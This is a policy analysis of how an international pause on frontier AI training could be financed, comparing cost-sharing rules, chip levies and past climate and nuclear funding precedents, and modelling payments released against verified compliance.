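The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of states accepting limits on a technology in return for help with its peaceful uses. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article IV affirms every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

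The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) delivers part of this help through its technical cooperation programme, which supports work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. In the early 2020s the programme's main fund had a target of roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions. Spread across more than 140 countries, that is less than €1 million each. Sums this small can hardly have dissuaded a government that was determined to build a bomb. They probably mattered more to the many states that had no such plans and wanted something in return for accepting inspections.

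Some civilian nuclear aid helped weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after promising to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. The deal predated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, and the reactor was not under international inspection.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology generally makes weapons programmes more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann's "Spreading Temptation" (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (2014) found a similar link for IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel. But Nicholas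 Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

These results are partly compatible, because a power station that runs on imported fuel is less useful for building a bomb than an enrichment plant. The correlations may also exaggerate the effect of assistance, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. The practical lesson is to share finished services freely and be much more careful with the means of producing them.

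Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not always keep its benefits for states that had accepted its limits. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rules, allowing it to buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty. An AI coalition would find it easier to exclude outsiders. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' control list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

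Iran's case shows how easily market access can be withdrawn as a reward. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, then complied less and less as the sanctions tightened. A state paid in cash each year would at least keep what it had already received if the agreement broke down.

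### Whether sharing spreads the danger

A chip that runs a hospital's diagnostic model can also be used in a forbidden training run. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about twelve days. A coalition that gave a country 1,000 of these chips, worth about $30 million, would give it the means to break the pause.

Cash would carry the same risk as a donated data centre if the recipient could buy chips with it. Either way, the coalition has to know where the chips are and how they are used, and the draft treaty's inspectors would need to monitor a donated data centre as closely as any other.

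Dennis and colleagues also warn that once a capable system is widely available in some forms, such as a downloadable model, nobody can recall it. They add that sharing technology can narrow the gap between leaders and followers, which might tempt a follower to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. A pause would forbid that race, but if the agreement collapsed, states would restart with whatever capabilities they had gained from the shared technology.

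Hosted access avoids much of this risk. The chips stay in a monitored data centre, and the recipient sends work to them over the internet. The operator can check whether a job looks like training and can suspend an account that breaks the rules. A reactor supplier has no similar way to switch off a reactor it has already delivered. The recipient also does not get a copy of the model, and the operator can restrict changes to it. The draft treaty would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model, which leaves room to adapt one to a local language.

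The recipient, however, would depend on the host. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them. If a country's hospitals relied on an American data centre, Washington would gain influence over a government that had joined only to be compensated. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread. The coalition could reduce this dependence by dividing the work among hosts in several countries, or by running a shared computing centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

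Hosted access also does little for a country that wants its own AI industry. The coalition could teach such a country to build and run data centres or to package chips, both of which Dennis and colleagues consider more realistic for newcomers than making advanced chips. The coalition should not share better training methods, because it could not take that knowledge back, whereas inspectors can count chips.

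### Claims on future AI profits

A coalition short of money could promise states a share of future AI earnings. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal for AI companies to commit to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold, which might be a noticeable fraction of world output. They also describe a fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally.

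These claims are poorly suited to a pause because they would be worth least if it were long, when a developing country would lose most. Suppose a claim pays $10 billion a year indefinitely, starting the year after the pause ends. At a 5% discount rate, it would be worth $200 billion on the day the pause ended. At the start of the pause, it would be worth $157 billion if the pause lasted five years, $75 billion if it lasted twenty, and nothing if it never ended.

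Companies might also try to escape the promise. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop this structure to attract investors. A binding contract would be safer than a pledge, though a government could still change the law once the sums became large.

Annual payments can give a state a reason to prolong the pause, while a share of later AI profits rewards it when the pause ends. Combining cash with a small share could balance these motives, but a large share could tempt the state to declare AI safe too early.

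### What each group would accept

South Korea would mostly want cash. Its estimated first-year loss is $66 billion, and computing time could not replace wages and taxes on that scale. It already has a defence treaty with the United States, so it may have less need for a security guarantee. If the pause agreement capped chip production, a guaranteed share of the permitted output could still be valuable, because scarcity might raise prices. Contributing governments would not have to budget for that share, but chip buyers everywhere would pay more.

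Taiwan might value a security guarantee above money, but China, which would help lead the coalition, would refuse to give one. The United States could offer its own guarantee, at the risk of losing China's support for the pause. Taiwan's compensation would therefore also have to be mainly cash or production rights.

The Netherlands restricts sales of advanced chip-making machines to China, partly at American request. Relaxing those limits as a benefit in kind would help ASML replace lost orders, but the machines could also help China make AI chips outside the monitored supply chain. The offer would therefore be safe only if inspectors had access to the plants that bought them.

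Governments that have invested in data centres would care most about replacement chips. A data centre whose chips wear out after five years is unlikely to operate much longer than that if a production cap keeps it from buying more. A right to buy replacements at the market price would cost contributors little and could be worth more to a Gulf state than a modest cash payment.

Developing countries differ too much for one package to suit them all. The coalition could let each choose between, say, $100 million of hosted computing time and $50 million in cash. The country in the earlier example, which valued the computing time at $44 million, would take the cash. A country that had planned to buy $60 million of computing time, and valued the other $40 million at the same 30 cents on the dollar, would value the computing time at $72 million and choose it over the cash.

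## Dividing the bill among the payers

Chip exporters would mostly want cash, so contributors to an AI fund would have to raise about $95 billion for its first year, the central estimate of losses outside the United States. One percentage point of that bill is $950 million, more than twice the $360 million in new money that all governments together promised the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Governments would therefore probably fight much harder over the rule for dividing an AI fund's costs than they do over the Multilateral Fund's.

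### Four ideas of a fair share

Under an ability-to-pay rule, richer states pay more, usually in rough proportion to national income. Statistics offices already publish the figures, and states don't have to agree on who is to blame. But national income has little to do with AI, so under the United Nations' version of this rule, Brazil would pay more than the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML.

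A responsibility rule would charge the states that created the risk. If responsibility were measured by the compute that each country's companies have used for frontier training, most of the bill would go to the United States. But Taiwan made the chips those companies used, and South Korea made much of the memory. If the rule counted suppliers too, it would also charge states that the fund is meant to pay.

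Under a benefit rule, each state would pay in proportion to the safety it gained. Nobody can measure that gain, and a government could cut its bill by claiming not to be worried. The obvious substitutes also produce very different bills. If a pause protects lives, population is a natural measure, and India, with about 18% of the world's people, would owe $17 billion. If it protects wealth, India would owe something closer to the $1 billion it would pay on the UN scale.

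An equal-sacrifice rule would require every state to give up the same share of its income, including what it already loses from the pause. Under the other three rules, the United States would pay the same amount whether its companies had lost nothing or $79 billion.

### The United Nations scale

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) divides the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027 by ability to pay. The calculation starts with each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and makes an allowance for debt. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the UN then reduces the income it counts by 80% of the percentage gap. For a country at half the world average, for example, the UN counts 60% of its income. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget, and the least developed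 countries each pay at most 0.01%.

Under the UN scale, the United States pays the maximum of 22%, China 20.004%, Japan 6.930% and Germany 5.692%. Taiwan has no share because it is not a UN member. China's share rose by 4.75 points in this one revision (The Japan Times, 2024). On a $95 billion bill, that increase would cost China another $4.5 billion a year. The UN will revise the scale again for 2028, so an AI fund that used these percentages would have to decide whether to update them too.

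The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council pay more than their regular shares of peacekeeping costs because of their special responsibility for security. The UN's *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations* put the 2025 shares at 26.2% for the United States and 23.8% for China. A similar premium could apply to these two countries as leaders of an AI pause. At the peacekeeping rates, they would together pay almost exactly half of the bill.

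### Why China pays nothing under the Montreal rule

The Multilateral Fund starts with the UN scale, removes the Article 5 countries, and raises the remaining shares until they add up to 100%. The Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026) lists 49 payers for 2027 to 2029, which account for 64.8% of the UN scale. Raising all their shares by the same factor would take the American share to 34%, but the 22% ceiling applies. The other 48 therefore pay 1.82 times their UN shares, which gives Japan 12.6% and Germany 10.4%. On the AI bill, the ceiling would save the United States $11.4 billion a year, which the other payers would cover.

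China, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pay nothing because they are Article 5 countries. Tajikistan does pay, although its share of the $360 million would come to only about $6,600 a year. These categories come from a treaty about refrigerants and would make little sense for AI. The United States would be unlikely to contribute $21 billion a year while China, its main rival, contributed nothing and might even claim compensation.

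China has long defended its status as a developing country in climate talks, where that status limits what others can ask of it. An AI fund could avoid classifying countries as developed or developing by charging any state whose companies had trained a model above the treaty's limit. China would then pay as an AI power without having to concede that it was a developed country.

Alternatively, governments could negotiate their shares. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, raises money from donors this way. China has both contributed to it and received its grants. But negotiation gives each donor a reason to wait and see what the others will offer.

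China could pay without appearing on a list of rich countries by adapting a proposal for climate finance. In an example from ecbi's *Climate Solidarity Alliance* (2026), an advocacy paper, Fiji pays €2 million into an international fund, and Australia repays it with a 50% bonus. Fiji's own climate fund receives €3 million, and Fiji counts as a contributor. Another developing country could make the repayment, as Brazil does for Antigua and Barbuda in another of the paper's examples. China could use such a scheme to support poorer members of an AI pause and describe its payments as cooperation between developing countries. This would suit fixed payments to poor states better than South Korea's claim, which is far too large for a series of small exchanges.

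### Three ways to split $95 billion

The table shows the same bill divided under three rules, in billions of dollars a year. The responsibility column uses invented shares of 70% for the United States, 20% for China and 10% for the other payers, who split their part according to their UN shares.

| Payer | UN scale | Montreal rule | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.9 | 20.9 | 66.5 |
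| China | 19.0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Japan | 6.6 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| United Kingdom | 3.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| France | 3.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 2.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Others | 33.4 | 38.6 | 5.8 |
| Total | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Japan's bill under the Montreal rule is eleven times its bill under the responsibility rule, so American allies would have good reason to argue for the responsibility rule. The responsibility figures are the least reliable because they depend on invented shares. If those shares were instead 80% for the United States and 10% for China, the United States would owe $76 billion and China $9.5 billion.

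The UN scale seems the most likely starting point. The United States and China have both accepted it for other purposes, and they would pay nearly the same amount under it, so neither government would have to explain why it was paying much more than its rival. South Korea would also have to pay, but the fund could deduct the $2.2 billion from its compensation.

### If the leaders count their own losses

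The $95 billion leaves out American losses, which the central estimate puts at $79 billion. No comparable estimate exists for China's chip makers and AI developers, but if they lose $50 billion, the pooled losses come to $224 billion. Under equal sacrifice, every state would bear a share of that total. The table uses UN shares as a rough substitute for income, with amounts in billions of dollars.

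| State | Own loss | Share of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79 | 49 | Receives 30 |
| China | 50 | 45 | Receives 5 |
| South Korea | 66 | 5 | Receives 61 |
| Taiwan | 18 | 0 | Receives 18 |
| Japan and the Netherlands | 6 | 18 | Pay 12 |
| All others | 5 | 106 | Pay 101 |

The two leading AI powers would claim more from the fund than they paid in, and countries with little AI industry would pay most of the bill. A country such as France or Brazil would surely refuse to compensate the United States for no longer building something that its own voters considered dangerous.

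The United States and China would therefore probably have to absorb their own losses. They might prefer to, because a claim would let foreign auditors examine the accounts of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Much of the American loss would fall on shareholders rather than the Treasury. If all $79 billion were profit taxed at the federal rate of 21%, the government would lose about $17 billion.

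If the United States and China absorbed their own losses, the fund would shrink from $224 billion to $95 billion. If they also contributed nothing to the fund, arguing that they had already sacrificed enough, every other country's UN share would rise by 72%. Japan would owe $11.4 billion and Germany $9.3 billion. Countries that had played little part in the AI race would be hard to persuade to pay that much.

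A much smaller fund would require the exporters to absorb some losses too. If the fund covered half the losses, it would need $47.5 billion, and the American share on the UN scale would be about $10.5 billion. South Korea would receive $33 billion less than it had lost. Under the participation constraint, it would join only if it valued the added safety at $33 billion a year or more, or if it would lose something by staying out.

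### Charging the AI industry

Governments could try to recover the money from AI companies. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and similar AMD chips to China, and the two companies agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. The deal shows that chip companies will pay a substantial charge to avoid losing sales.

It is less useful as a legal model. In *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, sets out the objections. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports from the states, and the law on export controls prohibits fees for export licences. Many of the chips leave from Taiwan, so the constitutional ban might not apply to them, and it is unclear who could sue apart from the two companies that had agreed to pay. Reinsch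 is more concerned that a government that takes a cut of restricted sales appears to be selling its security policy. An AI fund that depended on chip sales would have a similar conflict of interest, because tightening the limit on chip production would reduce its income.

A chip levy would also raise the least money when the fund needed it most. The table applies a 15% levy to Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were running at $430 billion a year in late 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last row assumes a production cap that allows only replacements for worn-out chips.

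| Fall in sales | Sales left | Levy raises | Losses outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 409 | 61 | 24 |
| 20% | 344 | 52 | 95 |
| 40% | 258 | 39 | 190 |
| 90% | 43 | 6 | 428 |

The levy covers just over half the losses in the central case and less than 2% under the production cap. The table assumes that the levy does not reduce sales. If higher prices cut sales by another five percentage points, the levy would raise $48 billion instead of $52 billion, and it would add about $24 billion to exporters' and investors' losses, equal to half its revenue. Cloud companies could also avoid the levy by designing chips for their own use.

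A levy on inference revenue would have a steadier base, since inference would continue during the pause. If companies earned a hypothetical $200 billion a year from inference, a 10% levy would raise $20 billion. But the companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in poor countries. Some customers could avoid the levy by running free, downloadable models on their own machines.

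The air-ticket tax is an encouraging precedent for such a levy. Presidents Chirac of France and Lula of Brazil proposed it in 2005 to help fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. France began collecting it in 2006 to support UNITAID, which buys medicines for poor countries. According to ecbi, the French tax raised €370 million in 2023 "with no discernible impact on air traffic or tourism". Each government collects such a tax under its own law, so willing countries can start without waiting for a treaty. But the tax works partly because nobody is trying to stop people flying, and an AI fund would need more than two hundred times as much money.

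Governments could instead tax only companies above a certain size, which would spare small developers and leave fewer companies to audit. If the tax applied to profits rather than exports, it would also avoid the American constitutional ban on export taxes. But most of the companies above the threshold would be American, so the United States would still bear most of the cost, much as it would under the responsibility rule. The United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies' revenue, which suggests that only a tax it collected itself would last.

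### When a contributor stops paying

Under any of these rules, a government can ignore its bill. The United States owes the UN about $5 billion, according to Associated Press' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). It paid nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026, then told Congress in August that it planned to pay another $850 million. The Trump administration has demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support, and some Republicans in Congress objected that the planned payment lacked strong enough conditions.

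The UN can do little about unpaid contributions. The General Assembly urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions" and encourages those in arrears to propose multi-year payment plans. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state can lose its General Assembly vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years. That penalty would not affect a permanent member's veto in the Security Council.

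Other treaty bodies rely mainly on publicity to get members to pay. The CTBTO, which monitors the ban on nuclear tests, publishes a list of who has paid. In late July, its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) showed that China had paid only part of its bill for the year. The Ozone Secretariat updates its list every month, but at the end of April 2026 members still owed $862,820 to the trust fund of the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty. That was more than a full year's contributions. The sums are tiny, so inability to pay can hardly explain most of the arrears.

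The Multilateral Fund can operate with late payments because its projects often run late too. The Montreal Protocol's parties decided only that contributors "should make timely payments" (InforMEA, *Decision XXXV/1*). They also let money that arrives late count towards the next budget. According to TEAP, they agreed that $246 million due in 2018 to 2020 would be used after 2023. An exporter that had closed its AI chip lines could not wait that long, because its workers and lenders would want their money in the meantime.

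An international body can run short of money when one large payer falls behind. By October 2026 the United States had paid the chemical weapons watchdog only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year, a weapons expert told Reuters (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel). The watchdog was short of a quarter of its budget and had already used up an €8 million reserve. Its head told staff that operations would pause in December, which could interrupt the destruction of newly found weapons in Syria.

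The UN's 22% ceiling limits how much any fund that adopts it can lose when a single government stops paying. Under the responsibility rule in the earlier table, an American default would remove 70% of the fund's income. Even with the ceiling, the fund would lose $20.9 billion a year, and the other contributors would have to pay 28% more to replace it. If they refused and the fund cut every payment by the same percentage, South Korea would receive $51.5 billion instead of $66 billion. A reserve large enough to cover one missed American payment would prevent those cuts for a year, but governments would have to raise the extra $20.9 billion before the pause began.

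## Judging how much of the pledged money would arrive

If governments honored their pledges to a pause fund as well as they honored their 2009 climate promise, commitments of $95 billion a year would bring in between about $29 billion and $79 billion. Both figures are illustrative, since they rest on that single promise. They differ mostly because of a disagreement over whether a loan counts as a payment.

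### The $100 billion goal

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. Governments later extended the goal to 2025. The word "mobilise" let donors count more than their own money. The total in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* includes government grants and loans, the donors' share of lending by development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped attract.

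The OECD keeps the tally at the donors' request. Its figures, in billions of dollars, are:

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 58.5 |
| 2018 | 79.9 |
| 2020 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 |

In 2020, developed countries fell about a sixth short of their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance, and they reached it two years late, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* (2024). They have paid more since. With the 2023 and 2024 totals from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), the average from 2020 to 2024 is $112 billion a year.

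Recipients have to repay most of this money. In 2022 donors provided $63.6 billion in loans and $25.6 billion in grants, with grants making up 22% of the reported total. Figures in Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026) imply that grants made up almost the same share in 2024, about $29 billion.

Oxfam, a charity that campaigns for more aid, puts the true value of the 2022 total at $28 billion to $35 billion in its *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025). It values a loan at what the borrower saves compared with borrowing commercially, and it marks down projects that have little to do with the climate. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for ten years at 2%, when the market rate is 5%. It saves $3 million a year, and those savings are worth $23 million today. The OECD would record $100 million, while Oxfam's method would give at most $23 million.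 A later Oxfam analysis, *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion*, finds an even larger gap for 2024.

Oxfam has an interest in reporting a low figure, but its treatment of loans is right for compensation. Unlike a wind farm, a closed chip line earns no income that could repay a loan. If South Korea lost $66 billion and received a loan of that size on the terms above, it would be only about $15 billion better off.

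### The $300 billion goal after Antalya

In November 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". This is triple the previous goal, but it also covers more kinds of finance. According to NRDC's *International Climate Finance Goals Tracker*, all climate finance from development banks now counts, including the part attributable to developing countries' own contributions to those banks. In the OECD's data for 2024, that part and the private investment it attracted came to about $27 billion. Including them raises the starting point from $137 billion to $164 billion without anybody paying more. Contributors to a pause fund might also try to broaden what counts, for instance by asking to include export credits for their own chip companies.

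The climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 did little to settle who will pay. Its proposed main agreement collapsed in the final hours, and many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Before the conference, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had called talk of fresh money "dead in the water" (quoted in Mint's *COP31's failure*).

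Hartzell's *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker* reports that most wealthy countries' multi-year pledges expired in 2025. Only five donors had announced new ones by the time of the conference. A Carbon Brief analysis, quoted in energysecurityfreedom's *When It Comes to Climate, Follow the Money*, found that public money pledged for the coming years had dropped from around $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. That drop overstates the likely fall in spending, since Germany, France and Japan may yet announce plans. But the aid budgets behind such pledges are shrinking too. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) reports that development aid fell 8.5% in 2024 and 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, for a combined fall of 30% in two years.

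### When a fund needs cash

Donors can meet a collective goal with almost any kind of finance, but a fund needs money in its account. The Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries under the UN climate treaties, has received only $2 billion of the $6 billion that the United States pledged to it. Governments pledged $10.3 billion in the fund's first funding round, including $3 billion from the United States. The Obama administration paid $1 billion before leaving office, and the first Trump administration then stopped the payments. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion more. In 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4 billion.

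The United States therefore paid a third of what it had promised. The unpaid $2 billion was about a fifth of all first-round pledges. The fund survived because other donors mostly paid, and its financing passed $3 billion in 2026, according to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year* (2026).

Deals between a few governments can also be slow. In 2021 France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union offered South Africa $8.5 billion over three to five years to help it move away from coal. Grants made up only about 4% of the offer. A year later, France and Germany had signed loans worth €600 million, or about 7% of the total. More loans followed, but the United States withdrew from the partnership in 2025. South Africa at least gets power stations and grid lines that can earn money to repay the loans.

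The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022 for poor countries that suffer climate disasters, is the climate fund most like a compensation fund. Donors have pledged $822 million, but it is unclear how much they have paid. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* puts contributions at about $630 million, while a campaigner quoted in Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) says the fund has received less than $500 million. The $630 million may include money that donors have signed agreements to give but have not yet paid.

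The loss and damage fund set aside $250 million for its first round and received 176 requests from 119 countries, totaling $2.8 billion, with almost 100 arriving on the last day. In July the board postponed its decisions until December because it had not reviewed most of the requests. Campaigners said it had raised the allocation to $342 million, 12% of the total requested. By November, four years after governments agreed to create it, the fund had not paid out anything (AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward*, 2026). Nepal, where floods in August killed more than 1,400 people, persuaded the board to hold an emergency meeting. The board set aside $20 million, less than 0.5% of the government's estimate of reconstruction costs, and Nepal still has to submit a proposal to receive it (CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid*).

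A pause fund could avoid some of this delay because it would have a few very large claimants instead of more than a hundred small ones. Reviewing claims faster would not solve the larger problem of having little money in the fund.

### Paying Ecuador not to drill

Ecuador's Yasuní initiative, in which a state asked others to pay it for giving up a profitable activity, is the closest case to paying a chip exporter. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of the country's reserves, under a national park in the Amazon. In return he asked for $3.6 billion from abroad, half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to *Ecuador Yasuni ITT Initiative*, published by the UN's biodiversity convention. Ecuador would bear the other half. The United Nations Development Programme ran a trust fund for the contributions, so donors did not have to give money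 directly to Correa's government.

Correa said in a speech reported in *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013) that Ecuador had received $13.3 million by August 2013, or 0.37% of the sum it sought. The fundraising team of fifteen had spent $7.3 million. Correa closed the trust fund and opened the area to drilling. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad.

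Donors had pledged another $116 million but not paid it, according to Amazon Watch, an environmental group. In total, they had promised less than 4% of what Ecuador asked for and paid about a tenth of what they promised. Most of the shortfall was money that donors never pledged. Germany, an early supporter, declined to pay into the fund because its development minister, Dirk Niebel, did not want to set a precedent of paying states for doing nothing.

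This record is probably too pessimistic a guide to an AI pause. No other government needed Ecuador's oil to stay underground, because one oil field makes little difference to the climate, and each could leave the others to pay. By contrast, the whole pause could fail if South Korea kept supplying memory for forbidden training. Contributors would also have committed themselves in a treaty, whereas Correa made his offer before he had any payers. But an exporter that stopped its sales before raising the money would be in the same position as Correa.

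### From promises to a delivery rate

A delivery rate is the money that arrives divided by the money promised. The table collects the cases above.

| Promise | Sum promised or sought | Delivered | Delay | Share in grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance goal for 2020 | $100 billion a year | $83.3 billion in 2020 | Two years | 22% in 2022 |
| Climate finance goal for 2035 | $300 billion a year | $137 billion in 2024, on the old definition | Not yet due | 22% in 2024 |
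| US pledges to the Green Climate Fund | $6 billion | $2 billion | Up to nine years, and the rest cancelled | All |
| South Africa's coal transition | $8.5 billion | About $0.6 billion signed in the first year | One year to the first large loans | 4% |
| Loss and damage fund | $822 million | Under $500 million received, none paid out | Four years so far | Mostly grants |
| Yasuní | $3.6 billion | $13.3 million | Abandoned after six years | All |

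The range below applies three of these rates to the central estimate of $95 billion a year. Each rate is rough because it rests on a single case.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | Collected from $95 billion | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance in 2020, counting loans in full | 83% | $79 billion | $16 billion |
| Money received by the loss and damage fund | 60% | $57 billion | $38 billion |
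| Oxfam's value for climate finance in 2022 | 30% | $29 billion | $66 billion |

The high figure is consistent with only the United States defaulting. If it paid a third of its $20.9 billion share on the UN scale and everyone else paid in full, the fund would collect $81 billion. The low figure is for a case where contributors replace most of the cash with loans. A treaty could require all contributions in cash, but governments might then pledge less.

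Late payment costs recipients something even when all the money arrives. At a discount rate of 5%, $95 billion paid two years late is worth $86 billion on the date it was due.

These rates may be too high for a pause fund, because they come from much smaller amounts of cash. The middle figure of $57 billion is 19 times what the Green Climate Fund financed in its record year, about 70 times everything donors have pledged to the loss and damage fund, and nearly 250 times the Multilateral Fund's average yearly budget for 2027 to 2029. It is also about twice what all developed countries gave in climate grants in 2024. A government might find $10 million for a fund without a debate in parliament, but it could not find $10 billion that way. At Yasuní's rate, the only one here for a scheme that offered payment for forgoing income, the pause fund would collect about $350 million.

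### What governments spend when they are afraid

Climate funds might be the wrong comparison, because governments rarely treat climate change as an emergency. They have raised far more money, and much faster, when they felt threatened. On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, but Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. On 28 October, 38 days after its request, the Treasury put $115 billion into eight large banks, which is more than a pause fund's first-year cost.

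Governments have the money, as their military budgets show. They spent $2.89 trillion on their armed forces in 2025, 2.9% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate cited by Jessop and James in *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response*. That increase was about $81 billion, close to the whole cost of the fund.

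But in both examples, governments spent mainly on themselves. The Treasury rescued American banks and recovered nearly all the money by selling the shares it had bought in them. Defence budgets pay mostly for a country's own soldiers and often for its own factories. A pause fund would send money abroad and get none of it back. Fear might make governments willing to spend $95 billion on AI safety, but they could choose to spend it on their own cyber defences or intelligence services.

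If governments adopted a pause in alarm, contributors would find money more easily, and exporters that feared a catastrophe would accept less compensation. If those exporters settled for half their losses, the fund would have enough even if only 60% of $95 billion in pledges arrived.

But the alarm could fade before the pause ended. Britain, which has tried to lead on climate change, said in July 2026 that it would switch some climate finance from grants to loans and use the savings to help pay for a cap on bus fares at home. A pause fund should therefore collect several years of payments at the start, while governments are still frightened. Two years of payments would total $190 billion, about a quarter of what Congress authorised for the bank rescue.

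If governments adopted a pause when there was no crisis, perhaps as a precaution, they would probably pay for it out of aid budgets. Exporters would see less danger than in a crisis and want their losses covered in full. If 30% of the pledged money arrived, the fund could not honestly promise South Korea $66 billion a year, because it would collect less than half of that for all claimants combined. It could promise less, but some exporters might not join. It would be safer for exporters' obligations to begin only once the first year's money was in the account. The pause might then start late or not at all, but no exporter would have to give up its sales in return for a pledge.

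## Releasing money against verified compliance

Once the first year's money is in the account, someone has to decide when a state has earned it. Paying early gives the state less reason to keep complying, while paying late leaves it with the risk that contributors break their promises. The best timing depends on how likely inspectors are to catch cheating and how much a state would gain from it.

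### When complying pays

Suppose a state would gain G by cheating, and inspectors would catch it with probability p. If they did, it would lose its payment T and suffer other penalties worth S. A state that complies receives T. A state that cheats can expect G + (1 − p) × T − p × S, because it keeps the payment if nobody notices. Complying is at least as good when:

p × (T + S) ≥ G

In an illustrative case, a chip exporter could earn an extra $6 billion by selling AI chips outside the monitored supply chain.

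| Chance of detection | Payments and penalties that must be at stake |
|---|---|
| 90% | $6.7 billion |
| 50% | $12 billion |
| 20% | $30 billion |
| 5% | $120 billion |

Good inspection saves a lot of money. At a 5% chance of detection, deterring this one exporter would take more than the fund's first-year budget of $95 billion.

Only money that an exporting state has not yet received can deter it from cheating. Under a five-year contract that pays $10 billion at the end of each year, the state has $50 billion to lose at the start but only $10 billion in the fifth year. With a 50% chance of detection and no other penalties, it would comply for four years and then cheat. The fund could prevent this by holding back $500 million from each of the first four payments until inspectors had certified the fifth year, so that the state would have $12 billion to lose in that year.

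Deterrence also weakens if the exporter doubts that contributors will pay. If it expects only 60% of the promised money to arrive, as with the pledges to the loss and damage fund, a promise of $12 billion deters it no more than a guaranteed $7.2 billion.

### Why money cannot stop a bid for dominance

A state that expects secret training to bring it lasting military and economic dominance has far more to gain than an exporter. If it valued that dominance at $5 trillion, then even with a 90% chance of detection, deterring it would require putting $5.6 trillion at stake, almost twice the world's military spending in 2025. If the state achieved that dominance, it could also ignore the penalties.

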